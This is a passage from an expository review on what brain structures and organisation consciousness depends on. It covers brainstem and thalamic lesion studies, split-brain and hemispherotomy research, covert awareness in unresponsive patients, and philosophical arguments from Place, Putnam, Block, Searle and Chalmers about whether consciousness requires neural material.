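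The two-cubic-millimetre region is where the two groups' injuries differed, and the patients' actual injuries were larger. The finding therefore doesn't show, as people sometimes conclude, that destroying less than two millionths of the brain's volume is enough to end consciousness. Two patients were comatose although their injuries missed the region, and one was not comatose although the injury hit it. The region's boundaries also can't be very precise, because there were only 12 comatose patients.

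Nobody has identified which cells in this area matter. Grady and colleagues review the candidates, which are mostly groups of neurons that release a particular transmitter. When researchers silence or destroy the neurons that make noradrenaline, serotonin, histamine or acetylcholine, animals stay awake about as long as usual or somewhat less. Inhibiting certain dopamine neurons reduces wakefulness by about a third. In one experiment, a toxin injected around the parabrachial nucleus, close to the region that Fischer's team identified, put rats into a coma. But other researchers have destroyed the nucleus on both sides in studies of taste and breathing without reporting any comas.

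The injections described earlier anaesthetise a whole rodent by acting on a few thousand brainstem neurons, but when researchers shut down the same area with a local anaesthetic or destroyed it, the animals did not lose arousal. So the injections may work through cells that an animal doesn't need in order to be awake.

Many groups of cells may keep the brain awake together, with coma following only when an injury damages most of them. *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury* describes supporting evidence from brain scans of comatose patients with head injuries, whose recovery depended on which combination of arousal centres had small bleeds. Grady and colleagues instead lean towards a group of neurons that nobody has yet tested, because wakefulness disappears abruptly as the cut moves up the brainstem. If many groups kept the brain awake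 together, wakefulness should decline gradually.

### The thalamus and the cortex

Small injuries to both sides of the central thalamus do not seem to cause coma on their own, though neurologists long thought they did. *Thalamic strokes that severely impair arousal extend into the brainstem* (2018) reports that strokes confined to the thalamus did not severely impair arousal, and that every patient with coma or stupor after a thalamic stroke also had brainstem damage.

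Jaakkola, Likitalo and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pure Thalamic Strokes Lead to Severe Impairment of Arousal?*, reached the same conclusion from hospital records in Turku, Finland. They found nine patients who had been comatose or stuporous after strokes involving the thalamus. Five recovered after treatment to reopen the blocked artery, though they still had thalamic damage. In the four who did not recover, the damage extended into particular parts of the brainstem, which were intact in the five who recovered and in 500 other stroke patients. This fits with animal experiments, in which cats that had lost almost the whole thalamus were awake and moving within one to three days.

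*Neuroanatomical Basis of Coma in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, a 2025 preprint on 476 stroke patients, 52 of them comatose, concludes instead that coma requires damage to both the brainstem and the thalamus. This is hard to reconcile with the 12 comatose patients in Fischer's study, whose injuries were in the brainstem. The basilar artery supplies much of both structures, so a single clot often damages both, and their effects may be hard to separate statistically. Either way, the preprint also counts against the old view that thalamic damage is enough to cause coma.

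According to *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, damage to the cortex generally causes a lasting coma only when it is widespread in both hemispheres, and damage to one hemisphere rarely causes one. In *Neuroanatomical Basis of Coma in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, even large strokes in the cortex or cerebellum did not cause coma without the deeper damage.

No single part of the cortex seems to be indispensable either. *Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem* compares 171 patients with cortical injuries, of whom 16 had lost consciousness for a prolonged period, 91 briefly and 64 not at all. No single location distinguished these groups. But the injuries that ended consciousness tended to be in areas that, in healthy people, become less active when the back of the brainstem becomes more active. This suggests that the areas belong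 to a network, though correlated activity is weak evidence of a direct connection.

### Maps of the arousal network

Edlow, Olchanyi and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal MRI reveals brainstem connections that sustain wakefulness in human consciousness*, tried to trace the physical connections. They scanned the brains of three people who had died without neurological disease, using a form of MRI that traces nerve fibres by the direction in which water diffuses along them, and stained sections of the same regions to identify the cells. The network they mapped links centres in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and basal forebrain with one another and with the cortex. Using scans of living people as well, they identified the ventral tegmental area, a group of dopamine neurons in the midbrain, as a hub. Cambareri, Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Subcortical Hubs of Brain Networks Sustaining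 Human Consciousness*, have since used scans of 168 healthy people to look for further hubs that doctors might stimulate.

These maps show which regions are connected, but a well-connected region may still be dispensable. Grady and colleagues describe experiments in which large burns to the ventral tegmental area and a neighbouring region impaired animals' movement without shortening the time they spent awake. Toxins injected there even made cats and rats sleep less.

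Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital found more direct evidence about the connections by scanning 16 patients in a coma after severe head injury and 16 matched controls. The patients had weaker connections from the brainstem to the thalamus and hypothalamus. Only one of four deep pathways outside the arousal network was weaker.

### Large losses that leave people conscious

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect an entire cerebral hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy, usually in children. The children recover some movement and thinking, and they can describe how they feel. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) concludes from a large literature that one hemisphere is enough for consciousness. One hemisphere can also keep an adult conscious during the Wada test, in which doctors briefly anaesthetise the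 other hemisphere by injecting a drug into the artery that supplies it. A child's brain might have had years to reorganise around a diseased hemisphere, but that can't explain the Wada result.

People can also lose much of the frontal lobes and remain conscious. In 1937 a young man in Barcelona fell onto an iron gate, and a spike went through both frontal lobes. He later married, raised two children and worked under supervision, and doctors examined him some sixty years after the accident. In the 1940s and 1950s surgeons cut frontal connections in tens of thousands of psychiatric patients. Many lost initiative and judgement, but they stayed awake and could hold a conversation. Neither the accident nor the operations destroyed every frontal area, so the remaining parts may have contributed to consciousness.

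The cerebellum has about four fifths of the brain's neurons, so losing it removes more neurons than losing any other part. The cortex has about 16 billion, which leaves around 1 billion for everything else, including the thalamus, the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Some people are born without a cerebellum. In 2014 doctors in China reported on a 24-year-old woman who had gone to hospital with dizziness and nausea. A scan showed fluid where her cerebellum should have been. She had not walked until she was seven and her speech was slightly slurred, but she was plainly conscious.

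The usual explanation is that the cerebellum has the wrong sort of wiring for consciousness. Incoming fibres excite granule cells, the tiny cells that make up nearly all of its neurons. Granule cells excite the much larger Purkinje cells, which inhibit a few clusters of output neurons. Granule cells don't excite one another, so a signal passes through in a few steps. Neighbouring strips of the cerebellum process different inputs in the same way, with little exchange between them. In the cortex, most neurons excite other cortical neurons, near and far, and receive signals back, so activity in one area can affect almost any other.

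Tononi and Koch think consciousness requires this mutual influence. Their theory accounts for the cerebellum, but researchers knew those facts before the theory existed, so they support it less than a successful prediction would. Another possible explanation is that the cerebellum contributes nothing because it doesn't make information available to the rest of the brain. Both explanations appeal to organisation. An explanation based on matter is harder to give, because the cerebellum consists of living neurons that use the same main transmitters as the cortex. Anyone who thinks the material matters has to identify some finer difference between the cerebellum and the cortex, or accept that living nervous tissue isn't enough by itself.

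People without a cerebellum show that the rest of the brain can be conscious without one, but they can't show that a healthy cerebellum has no experience of its own. Few researchers take seriously the possibility that it does, though a patient's report could not rule it out.

### Children born with almost no cortex

In hydranencephaly, fluid fills most of the space where a child's cortex should be, usually because the brain's blood supply was interrupted before birth. The brainstem and some of the thalamus generally survive. Many doctors assume that these children have no conscious experience.

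The neuroscientist Björn Merker disagrees. In 2004 he spent a week with five of these children, aged ten months to five years, and their families. In a 2007 article he described them smiling, laughing and fussing in response to what happened around them, and showing preferences for familiar people and music. He argued that the upper brainstem can support a basic form of consciousness without the cortex.

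Critics reply that brainstem circuits might produce smiles and cries without any experience, and that most of these children keep some fragments of cortex. None of the children can describe an experience, so researchers can't rely on verbal reports, the usual evidence. If Merker is right, the brainstem does more than keep the cortex awake, and researchers who treat the cortex as the only place where experience arises are wrong. The observations are suggestive but hardly strong enough to settle the question.

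### Surgery that cuts only connections

Most brain injuries destroy cells along with their connections. To stop seizures spreading, surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the band of some 200 million fibres that joins the hemispheres. This comes closer to changing the connections alone, because it leaves the cortex on both sides in place.

*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic split-brain result. An experimenter flashes "hot" to the left of where the patient is looking, so it reaches the right hemisphere, and "dog" to the right, so it reaches the left. The patient reports only "dog", because the left hemisphere controls speech. Asked to draw the word with the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, the patient draws a fire. Each hemisphere has processed its own word, but the patient never reports the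 combination, "hot dog".

Outside the laboratory, these patients behave quite normally and say that they feel unchanged. This suggests that each patient is still one person, although the tests suggest two streams of consciousness, and *Split-Brain* presents the conflict as an unresolved paradox. On either interpretation the patient remains conscious, so consciousness doesn't require the exchange across the callosum. *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation* reports that the slow waves of sleep cross between the hemispheres much less after the operation, but that one-sided sleep does not appear.

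Bekir and colleagues compared three patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut with a fourth, BT, who still had about a centimetre of it at the back. According to UC Santa Barbara, BT's surgeon had planned to cut all of it but stopped because a nearby artery was becoming congested. Anatomists usually link the rearmost fibres to vision, so the team expected BT to combine visual information across the hemispheres but fail the tests of touch, language and spatial skill.

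BT passed all the tests. In one, the experimenter touched a finger on one hand, out of sight, and the patient had to indicate the matching finger on the other hand. BT could do this, but the patients with a complete cut were reliable only when the touch and the response were on the same hand. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, a brain-imaging study from the same programme, supports the result with recordings of network activity.

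A small remnant of the anatomy can therefore sustain much the same exchange of information as the whole. BT was first tested almost six years after surgery, while the others were tested between six months and about three years after theirs, so BT may have needed time to recover this exchange. One patient can't show how common such recovery is.

In a hemispherotomy, a more drastic operation, the surgeon leaves the diseased cortex in the skull with its blood supply but cuts its connections to the other hemisphere, the thalamus and the brainstem. The isolated tissue can't control the body, and almost no sensory signals reach it. If it had experiences, neither the patient nor anyone else could find out by asking.

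Colombo and colleagues looked for evidence in the EEG. They used recordings from ten children who were awake, made before the operation and between about 7 and 35 months after it. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large area at the back and side in three. The researchers measured how quickly the strength of the signal falls as the frequency rises, which roughly follows

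$$P(f) \propto f^{\beta},$$

where $P$ is the power at frequency $f$ and $\beta$ is a negative number called the spectral exponent. When slow waves dominate, $\beta$ becomes more negative. It does so in deep sleep, in general anaesthesia and in many unresponsive patients.

After surgery, the exponent in the isolated cortex fell in all ten children. Its average lay between the values for healthy children in the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep, even though the patients were awake and the connected hemisphere had values typical of wakefulness. The connected hemisphere had also lost its fibres to the other side, so the slow waves in the isolated cortex most likely came from the loss of input from below the cortex. These waves were smaller and longer than those of ordinary sleep, and the isolated cortex lacked spindles, the short bursts that the thalamus generates.

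This suggests that the isolated cortex has little or no experience, but the inference isn't secure. People woken from the deepest stage of sleep report having had no experience only about 70 per cent of the time, and children with a genetic condition called Angelman syndrome are conscious despite prominent slow waves. Earlier brain imaging was ambiguous too. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* that the isolated hemisphere resembled that of a patient with diminished consciousness. A later and larger imaging study found well-preserved networks, and its researchers suggested that the hemisphere might be an "island of awareness". Such networks can also persist under general anaesthesia, so they don't show that the hemisphere is conscious. Colombo and colleagues recommend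 testing the isolated cortex with magnetic pulses, the method used to measure the perturbational complexity index.

### The power-supply objection

A brainstem injury may end consciousness in the way that unplugging a computer stops a program, by cutting off something the program needs to run. If so, the injury shows only that the brainstem is an enabling condition for consciousness, not that consciousness arises there.

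Good evidence supports this interpretation. Some of the animals whose midbrain had been cut through regained a waking EEG and a daily rhythm over the following month, although the cut never healed. The forebrain apparently adapted to working without the brainstem's signals. Dreams are also evidence, because a dreaming person has experiences while asleep, contrary to Grady and colleagues' premise that consciousness requires wakefulness. The system that keeps people awake therefore can't simply be the system that makes them conscious.

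But "power supply" is a misleading name for what the brainstem provides, because the isolated cortex in Colombo's patients still receives oxygen and glucose from the blood, and its neurons still fire. It has lost the brainstem signals that change how its neurons respond to one another. Without them, cortical neurons tend to alternate between activity and silence about once a second, and the silences interrupt any longer exchange between areas. So a brainstem injury probably ends consciousness by changing the cortex's dynamical organisation.

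That supports the necessity claim but doesn't prove it, because the same injury also changes the chemistry of cortical cells by depriving them of acetylcholine, noradrenaline and other transmitters. As with an anaesthetic, either change could be what ends consciousness.

A better test would be an injury that leaves the arousal system working. Split-brain surgery does this, because both hemispheres stay connected to the brainstem, but it changes what information the patient can combine and does not end consciousness. Local damage to the cortex also leaves the arousal system working. After an injury to the underside of the visual cortex, some people see only in shades of grey, although they are as awake as before. The injury has removed one kind of experience, so it doesn't explain why they have any experience at all. It has also destroyed tissue along with its organisation.

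The objection doesn't apply to the cerebellum either. A healthy person's cerebellum is alive, well supplied with blood and constantly active, yet people who lose it remain conscious, so a lack of power can't explain why it matters so little to consciousness.

The vegetative state, which many doctors now call unresponsive wakefulness, comes closest to what is needed. These patients open their eyes, sleep and wake, so at least part of the arousal system works, but they show no sign of awareness. In 2000 Hume Adams, David Graham and Bryan Jennett published a study of 49 people who had died in this state. Some of the brains had little visible damage to the cortex or the brainstem but severe damage to the thalamus, the white matter (mostly fibres connecting brain areas), or both.

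If those patients really were unconscious, they lost consciousness because parts of the brain could no longer communicate, even though the cortex was largely intact and the brainstem was still waking it. This is about the strongest support that injuries give the necessity claim, but it depends on the diagnosis, which doctors make from behaviour.

### Patients who were conscious after all

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues described a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months after a road accident. They asked her, while she lay in a brain scanner, to imagine playing tennis and then walking through the rooms of her home. The two tasks activated different areas of her brain, and each activated the same areas as in healthy volunteers. The activity lasted until she heard an instruction to rest, which makes an automatic reaction to the words unlikely. She seems to have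 been conscious during an examination that found no sign of consciousness.

The largest study of such patients is *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, by Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024). At six centres, they studied 241 people with brain injuries who did not visibly respond to commands, and used functional MRI, EEG or both to look for a response in the brain. They found a response in 60 people, or 25 per cent.

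People often misreport this result. For example, *Can she hear me?*, a 2026 article on what such patients may experience, applies the figure of up to one in four to patients diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness. But 101 of the 241 patients already had a diagnosis of minimally conscious state because they showed some sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes.

| Diagnosis at the bedside | Patients | Brain response to commands |
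|---|---|---|
| Coma or vegetative state | 140 | 28 (20%) |
| Minimally conscious, not following commands | 101 | 32 (32%) |
| Total | 241 | 60 (25%) |

So about one in five of the people whom doctors would have called unconscious were following instructions. The true proportion could be higher. Bodien and colleagues gave the same tests to 112 patients who did follow commands at the bedside, and detected a response in only 43 of them, or 38 per cent. If the tests miss covertly conscious patients at the same rate, the proportion in the first row would be

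$$\frac{0.20}{0.38} \approx 0.5.$$

This calculation is only an illustration, since the two groups have different injuries and it assumes no false positives. The tests themselves also call for caution, because the proportion of patients with covert responses ranged from 2 to 45 per cent between centres, and in patients who had both MRI and EEG, the two methods agreed barely more often than expected by chance. The researchers designed the analysis to avoid false positives, and they think fluctuations in awareness may explain part of the disagreement.

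A broken connection can explain the lack of movement. *What names for covert awareness?* cites a covertly aware patient with damage to the fibres between the thalamus and the motor cortex. This patient could still understand instructions but could no longer act on them. Locked-in syndrome, a more familiar example, typically follows damage to the front of the pons, a centimetre or two from the region that Fischer's team linked to coma. It leaves people fully conscious but able to move only their eyes.

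The lesion studies therefore show which injuries abolish responses and, in coma, the sleep-wake cycle, but they do not show for certain which injuries abolish consciousness. Most of the comatose patients probably had no experience, but some patients in any such group may have been conscious without anyone noticing. The same doubt applies to the 49 people whose brains Adams, Graham and Jennett examined, all of whom died before such tests were in use.

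### Stimulating the thalamus

If a missing signal keeps an otherwise capable brain unconscious, replacing the signal might restore consciousness. Surgeons have tried this since the 1960s by placing electrodes deep in the brain, most often in the central thalamus. Tasserie, Uhrig and colleagues could switch arousal on and off this way in anaesthetised monkeys (*Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness*, 2022).

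The results in patients are less clear. *A human brain network linked to restoration of consciousness* (Warren, Raguž and colleagues, 2025) describes 40 people who received an electrode on one side of the thalamus, typically six months after a cardiac arrest or head injury. A year later, 11 had improved by at least one diagnostic category, for example from unresponsive to minimally conscious. There was no control group, and some people recover by themselves in this period, especially if they are young. The median age at injury was 19 for those who improved and 39 for the rest.

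The patients who improved also had more surviving grey matter and milder impairment to begin with. Stimulation seemed to work best at the lower edge of the thalamus, next to fibres that connect the brainstem and the hypothalamus, although this result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of places tested. Both findings fit the idea of a brain that is capable of consciousness but lacks arousal. An electric current contains none of the chemicals that brainstem cells release, so if it can wake such a brain, the brainstem's contribution may not depend on its particular material. But the current might work by making surviving fibres release those same chemicals, and no experiment in patients has ruled this out.

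Even when treatment works, it may work only partly. In *Deep brain stimulation of the central thalamus restores arousal and motivation*, stimulation brought a severely injured patient from a sleeping state to full wakefulness, but the patient regained some behaviour only temporarily. *What are the neural networks that have been modulated*, a 2026 review of treatments aimed at particular brain areas, found too few patients who responded to tell whether the choice of network made a difference. Edlow's team has begun to test its map by stimulating the midbrain hub in people in comas after head injuries, according to NIH's *Researchers Map Neural Connections Key to Wakefulness in the Human Brain* (2024).

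## 1956 to 2025: From mental states as brain tissue to the neuron-replacement argument

Drugs, injuries and electrodes change how a brain works, but they always act on living tissue, so studying their effects can't show whether consciousness could occur in another material. Philosophers have tried to settle that question by argument. Their modern debate began with the identity theory, the view that experiences are brain processes.

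In 1956 the psychologist U. T. Place proposed, as a scientific hypothesis, that consciousness is a process in the brain (*Is Consciousness a Brain Process?*). Many philosophers thought that logic ruled this out, because people can describe their pains without knowing that they have brains, so "pain" can't mean the same as any description of neurons. Place agreed that the meanings differ, but argued that the two could still be the same thing. A table can be an old packing case even though "table" doesn't mean "packing case", and people find this out by looking at the table.

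Correlation alone would not establish that consciousness is a brain process. The tides follow the moon, but a record of the tides isn't a record of the moon. Lightning counts as an electrical discharge because the discharge explains why an observer sees a flash. Place argued that consciousness is likewise a brain process if events in the brain explain what people report about their experiences. He blamed much of the resistance to this view on the mistaken belief that someone who reports a green after-image is looking at a green object on a screen inside the head. In his view there is no such object, so it doesn't matter that nothing in the brain is green.

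Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, defended the theory mainly for its simplicity. If sensations were separate from the brain processes they accompany, special laws would have to connect them with arrangements of billions of neurons. Smart found such laws unbelievable because he expected the ultimate laws of nature to concern simple constituents such as particles, though he admitted that this was largely "a confession of faith". He was also unsure whether he had fully answered the objection that, even if having a yellow after-image is a brain process, its yellowness seems to be a further property that physics leaves out.

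The identity theory doesn't by itself make the brain's material essential. Place wrote of identifying consciousness with a pattern of brain activity, and a pattern is a form of organisation. But if pain is one particular chemical process, just as lightning is an electrical discharge, then a creature without that process can't be in pain, however its parts are organised.

### The octopus and the drinks machine

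In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), Putnam argued that an identity theorist has to find a physical and chemical state that occurs in every creature in pain and never in a creature that can't feel pain. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses must all be capable of being in that state, and so must any extraterrestrial that feels pain. The theorist must do the same for every other mental state. If hunger goes with one chemical state in a mammal and a different one in an octopus, the theory fails, and Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that some such case exists.

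The idea that one kind of mental state can occur in physically different kinds of system became known as multiple realisability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out Putnam's argument in two premises: some mental kinds are multiply realisable, and no multiply realisable kind can be identical with any one physical kind. Together these imply that some mental kinds aren't identical with any one physical kind, so critics have to reject a premise or narrow the identity claim. The philosopher David Lewis narrowed it to particular species. Pain might be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs, much as temperature is the average energy of moving molecules in a gas but something else in empty space.

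Putnam's own proposal was that pain is a functional state, which means that its causes and effects define it. He described such states with a machine table. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, which first appeared in 1978, gives a simple example, a machine that sells drinks for ten cents:

| Coin inserted | Machine in state 1 | Machine in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | Gives nothing, goes to state 2 | Gives a drink, goes to state 1 |
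| 10 cents | Gives a drink, stays in state 1 | Gives a drink and 5 cents, goes to state 1 |

The table defines both states completely without mentioning what the machine is made of, so a device with gears and a device with chips could both satisfy it. Functionalists of this kind think that a vastly larger table, with sensory signals as inputs and movements as outputs, could define a mental state such as pain or hunger. Putnam's tables also allowed for chance by giving a probability for each possible next state.

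In favour of this view, Putnam pointed out that people judge whether an animal is hungry from its behaviour. Similar behaviour is some evidence of similar functional organisation, but much weaker evidence of similar chemistry. He conceded that the eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately and are nearly identical physically, so evolution might conceivably have arrived at the same chemistry of pain everywhere, but he thought this a very ambitious assumption.

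The octopus is weaker evidence for the sufficiency claim than people often suppose. Its brain is laid out differently from ours, but it too consists of neurons that fire and release transmitters. If octopuses feel pain, as Putnam assumed, then nervous systems with different anatomies can produce it. This doesn't show whether anything other than a nervous system could, and Putnam's cases of pain in silicon or Martian slime were imaginary.

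### Are there real cases?

Later critics doubted that even living animals provide many genuine examples of the same mental state occurring with different kinds of brain state. In 1999 William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the usual examples depend on an unfair comparison. Philosophers describe mental states coarsely, so that a person and an octopus can both count as hungry, but describe brains so finely that any small difference counts as a different kind of brain state. When Bechtel and Mundale used the same level of detail for both, they found that mental and neural kinds matched across species. Neuroscientists also study macaques to learn about human vision, which would make little sense if each species had its own visual mechanism.

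In a 2012 paper and a 2016 book, Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro proposed a stricter test, under which two systems count as different realisations only if they do the same thing in relevantly different ways. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one don't qualify, because they pull corks in the same way. In a well-known experiment, researchers rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of developing ferrets towards the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The animals could see, but not as well as normal ferrets. Polger and Shapiro conclude that the rerouted tissue wasn't doing quite the same thing, so the case fails their test. They think genuine cases exist but are fairly rare.

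Their test isn't easy to apply. In 2012 they rejected the camera-like eyes of mammals and the compound eyes of insects as an example of multiple realisation, but in the book they accept it. Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that the test would exclude many cases in which an organism maintains a function despite changes in its parts, which is one of the most characteristic things living systems do. Ken Aizawa and Carl Gillett go further. They think multiple realisation is common at every level of biology, from proteins upwards.

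This matters more for the identity theory than for the question of organisation and matter. Polger and Shapiro don't count the two corkscrews as multiple realisation because the choice of metal makes no difference. They might also refuse to count a silicon brain that worked in just the same way as a brain of neurons and was just as conscious, but its material would still be irrelevant. The scarcity of actual cases is also weak evidence about possible ones, since all the undisputed minds on Earth depend on neurons. Polger and Shapiro reply that claims about what is possible need evidence too, and that widespread actual cases would be the best evidence. That is fair, but it shows only that the sufficiency claim lacks support, not that it is false.

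### A nation in place of a brain

Block attacked functionalism by describing a system that has the right organisation but seems to have no experience. He imagined a robot with a human-looking body and a hollow head full of tiny men, each with one task. For instance, when a card on the wall reads G and input light 17 comes on, one man presses output button 191 and changes the card to M. Together the men carry out a machine table that describes you, so the robot reacts to everything as you would.

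In the more famous version, the people of China, about a billion at the time, take over the tiny men's tasks for an hour. Two-way radios connect them with one another and with the artificial body, and satellites display the current state to everyone. If having the right machine table is enough for a mind, this system feels whatever you would feel. Block strongly doubts that it feels anything. Philosophers call this the absent qualia argument, because *qualia* are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the hurt of a headache.

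A billion people would not be enough. A machine table needs an entry for every overall state, and just thirty on-off switches have $2^{30}$, or about 1.07 billion, overall states. Having people stand in for neurons would be more efficient, with each person covering about 86. Neither adding people nor assigning them neurons would affect the argument, because Block needs only a system that is possible in principle. For the same reason, he doesn't mind that the nation would be slow. We might meet intelligent creatures so slow that we could follow their conversations only with time-lapse films.

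Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains and Programs*, argued that running a program is never enough for intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be about things. In his example, someone who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols and, without understanding them, produces answers that make sense to Chinese speakers. Searle held that intentionality comes from causal features of the brain. He thought that even a program that simulated the firing of every neuron would leave out "what matters about the brain, namely its causal properties" (quoted in the University of St Andrews' *Objections and Responses*).

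Searle thought a machine could have a mind if it had causal powers equal to the brain's. But he didn't specify which powers these are, so we can't use his view to tell whether a silicon system has them. His argument was also mainly about programs, which are abstract sets of rules, whereas a physical system organised like a brain has causes and effects of its own.

Both arguments rely heavily on the feeling that a nation, or a network of water pipes, couldn't be conscious. Chalmers replies that it is just as hard to believe that 100 billion neurons could be conscious, and yet they are. Block had anticipated this objection, asking whether "a hunk of quivering gray stuff" is any more likely to have experiences than a crowd of little men. He answers that we at least know that brains are conscious, because we have them. He adds that the crowd is designed to mimic us, so its wincing isn't evidence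 that it feels pain.

Block is right that we can disregard our doubts about whether brains are conscious, but this doesn't justify trusting our doubts about nations. Brains are the only case anyone can check, and our intuition about which physical things are conscious gets that case wrong, which is a reason not to rely on it in others.

In a less famous example from the same essay, explorers settle in a region of space where tiny people fly ships the size of electrons and protons, imitating the behaviour of ordinary particles. After some years of eating the local food, the explorers consist mostly of these ships. Block thinks that they would feel pain as before, because the electrochemical mechanisms in their synapses still work the same way. So he agrees with functionalists that it doesn't matter what the brain is ultimately made of, but disagrees with them about how much of its mechanism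 a copy has to preserve.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers tried to get past this clash of intuitions with an argument that starts from an ordinary human brain. If $s_i(t)$ is the state of component $i$ at time $t$, and $x(t)$ is the input from the senses, his definition of functional organisation amounts to a rule for each component,

$$s_i(t+1) = f_i\big(s_1(t), \ldots, s_n(t), x(t)\big),$$

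together with rules for the outputs. In a brain the components are neurons, along with glia, the brain's other main type of cell, if they affect the processing.

If organisation is not enough for consciousness, you could have a functional isomorph made of silicon chips that follows the same rules as your brain but has no experience at all. Chalmers calls it Robot. In his example, you and Robot are watching a basketball game, with players in bright red and yellow and a roaring crowd. You both complain of a headache, but only you see the colours and feel the pain.

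We can imagine a series of intermediate systems. In the first, a chip replaces one of your neurons. Tiny converters turn the electrical and chemical signals that reach the chip into digital ones and turn its output back again, so the neighbouring neurons receive exactly what they would have received before. In the second, another chip replaces a neighbouring neuron, and the two chips exchange digital signals directly. The patch of silicon grows with each system until it has replaced the whole brain, and the last system is a copy of Robot. Every system has the same functional organisation as you, so they all behave as you do.

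You have vivid experience, and Robot by assumption has none. Somewhere along the series experience must therefore either vanish suddenly or fade away.

If consciousness vanished suddenly as chips replaced neurons, replacing a single neuron would wipe out a whole field of vivid experience, and switching between that neuron and its chip would turn the experience on and off. One could narrow the change further, to a few molecules within the neuron. Chalmers objects that any point at which this happened would be arbitrary, and that it would require a discontinuity in the laws of nature unlike any other we know.

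Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, finds the blinking less strange than it sounds. Some researchers think ordinary experience consists of separate frames with gaps between them. If they are right, experience blinks on and off all the time, and nobody notices because nobody has any experience during a gap. The objection about natural laws is more serious, and it doesn't depend on the blinking.

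If experience faded instead, some system in the middle, which Chalmers calls Joe, would have a dim version of your experience. Where you see bright red, Joe sees a faded pink, and he hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble. But because Joe is your isomorph, he talks about the brilliant colours and the terrible noise, and he complains of a throbbing headache when he feels only a twinge. He reasons as well as you do, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences and can't discover it.

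Chalmers finds this very hard to believe. Experience fades in everyday life, for example when people fall asleep, but their abilities fade with it, and a drowsy person doesn't insist on being wide awake. Some patients with brain damage are blind and deny it, but unlike Joe, they also have impaired judgement.

Searle had suggested that the patient might instead know the truth but be unable to express it. As the silicon spreads, you want to shout that you are going blind, but you hear your own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in such a brain could correspond to the horrified thought. The remaining neurons are doing what they always did when you were enjoying the game, and the chips are doing what the missing neurons would have done. You could have the horrified thought only if thoughts can occur independently of everything that happens in the brain.

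If sudden loss and fading are both implausible, so is the assumption that led to them, and Robot is probably conscious. The same reasoning would apply to Block's nation, since people with radios could replace the neurons just as chips could. It would even apply to one person who did all the work and kept a written record of every neuron's state.

### A switch between two circuits

The fading argument shows at most that isomorphs have some experience. An isomorph might still see blue where you see red. Gradual replacement doesn't rule this out, because each person in the series could see slightly shifted colours without being mistaken about anything. Chalmers therefore added a second argument.

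Suppose again that you see red and your silicon isomorph sees blue. In the cases between you, chips have replaced 10 per cent of the brain, 20 per cent and so on. Red and blue are too different to be linked by ten unnoticeable steps, so two neighbouring cases must differ noticeably in experience, although they share at least nine tenths of their parts. For simplicity, suppose that you are the first of these two and that the second, Bill, sees blue.

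Now a surgeon installs a copy of Bill's silicon circuit in your head as a backup, with a switch that puts either your own circuit or the copy in charge. While you look at an apple, someone flips the switch. You are now practically the same system as Bill, so the apple should go from looking red to looking blue. Flipping the switch repeatedly should make the two colours dance before your eyes. But your functional organisation is the same as if nobody had touched the switch, so you don't flinch, hesitate or remark on anything. Chalmers thinks it absurd that a rational person who is paying attention could miss such a change.

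He adds that molecules in the brain are constantly moving and changing while neurons keep their functions. If experience depended on such molecular details, our colour experiences might be changing now without our noticing. This is a problem for the view that the exact molecular make-up matters, but much less of a problem for the view that consciousness requires living neurons, because neurons stay alive through ordinary molecular change.

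Chalmers acknowledges some gaps in the argument. It doesn't exclude very small shifts of shade, shifts at the unattended edge of vision, or differences that depend only on a system's speed or history. The replaced part also has to be small. If half the brain changed at once, a critic could say that the switch had created a new person, who would remember no change.

van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let’s Dance!*, think that this criticism applies even when the part is small. They call the person with the original visual cortex CarboBob and the person with the silicon copy SiliBob. When the switch flips, the experience of the connected system changes. It doesn't follow that either system has an experience of change. To notice one, SiliBob would have to compare the blue apple with a memory of a red one. But people probably recall a colour by using some of the same visual machinery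 that they use to see it, and that machinery is now silicon. So SiliBob remembers the apple as blue too and notices nothing.

This is a strong reply if memory for colour works in that way. SiliBob is still mistaken about the past, since the apple did look red a moment ago, but a false memory is much easier to accept than Joe's error about what he is experiencing now. One of their supporting examples, in which the whole brain is replaced at once, is weaker, because Chalmers set that case aside on the grounds that it might create a new person. They reply that the size of the replaced part makes no relevant difference, but anyone who thinks that keeping nine tenths of a brain is enough for a person to survive the switch will disagree.

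The reply also doesn't affect the fading argument, because Joe isn't comparing two moments. In 1996 Chalmers thought the dancing qualia argument was the stronger of the two, but according to Mogensen, he now thinks the fading argument is.

### What the argument is meant to show

Chalmers presents this as an argument from plausibility, not a proof. An opponent can still hold that experience would vanish suddenly, or that it would fade without Joe noticing, though Chalmers finds both implausible. His conclusion is about the laws of nature in our world. He grants that a silicon isomorph without experience may be logically possible, just as a world without relativity is. His principle is also compatible with some forms of dualism, which hold that experience is something beyond the physical.

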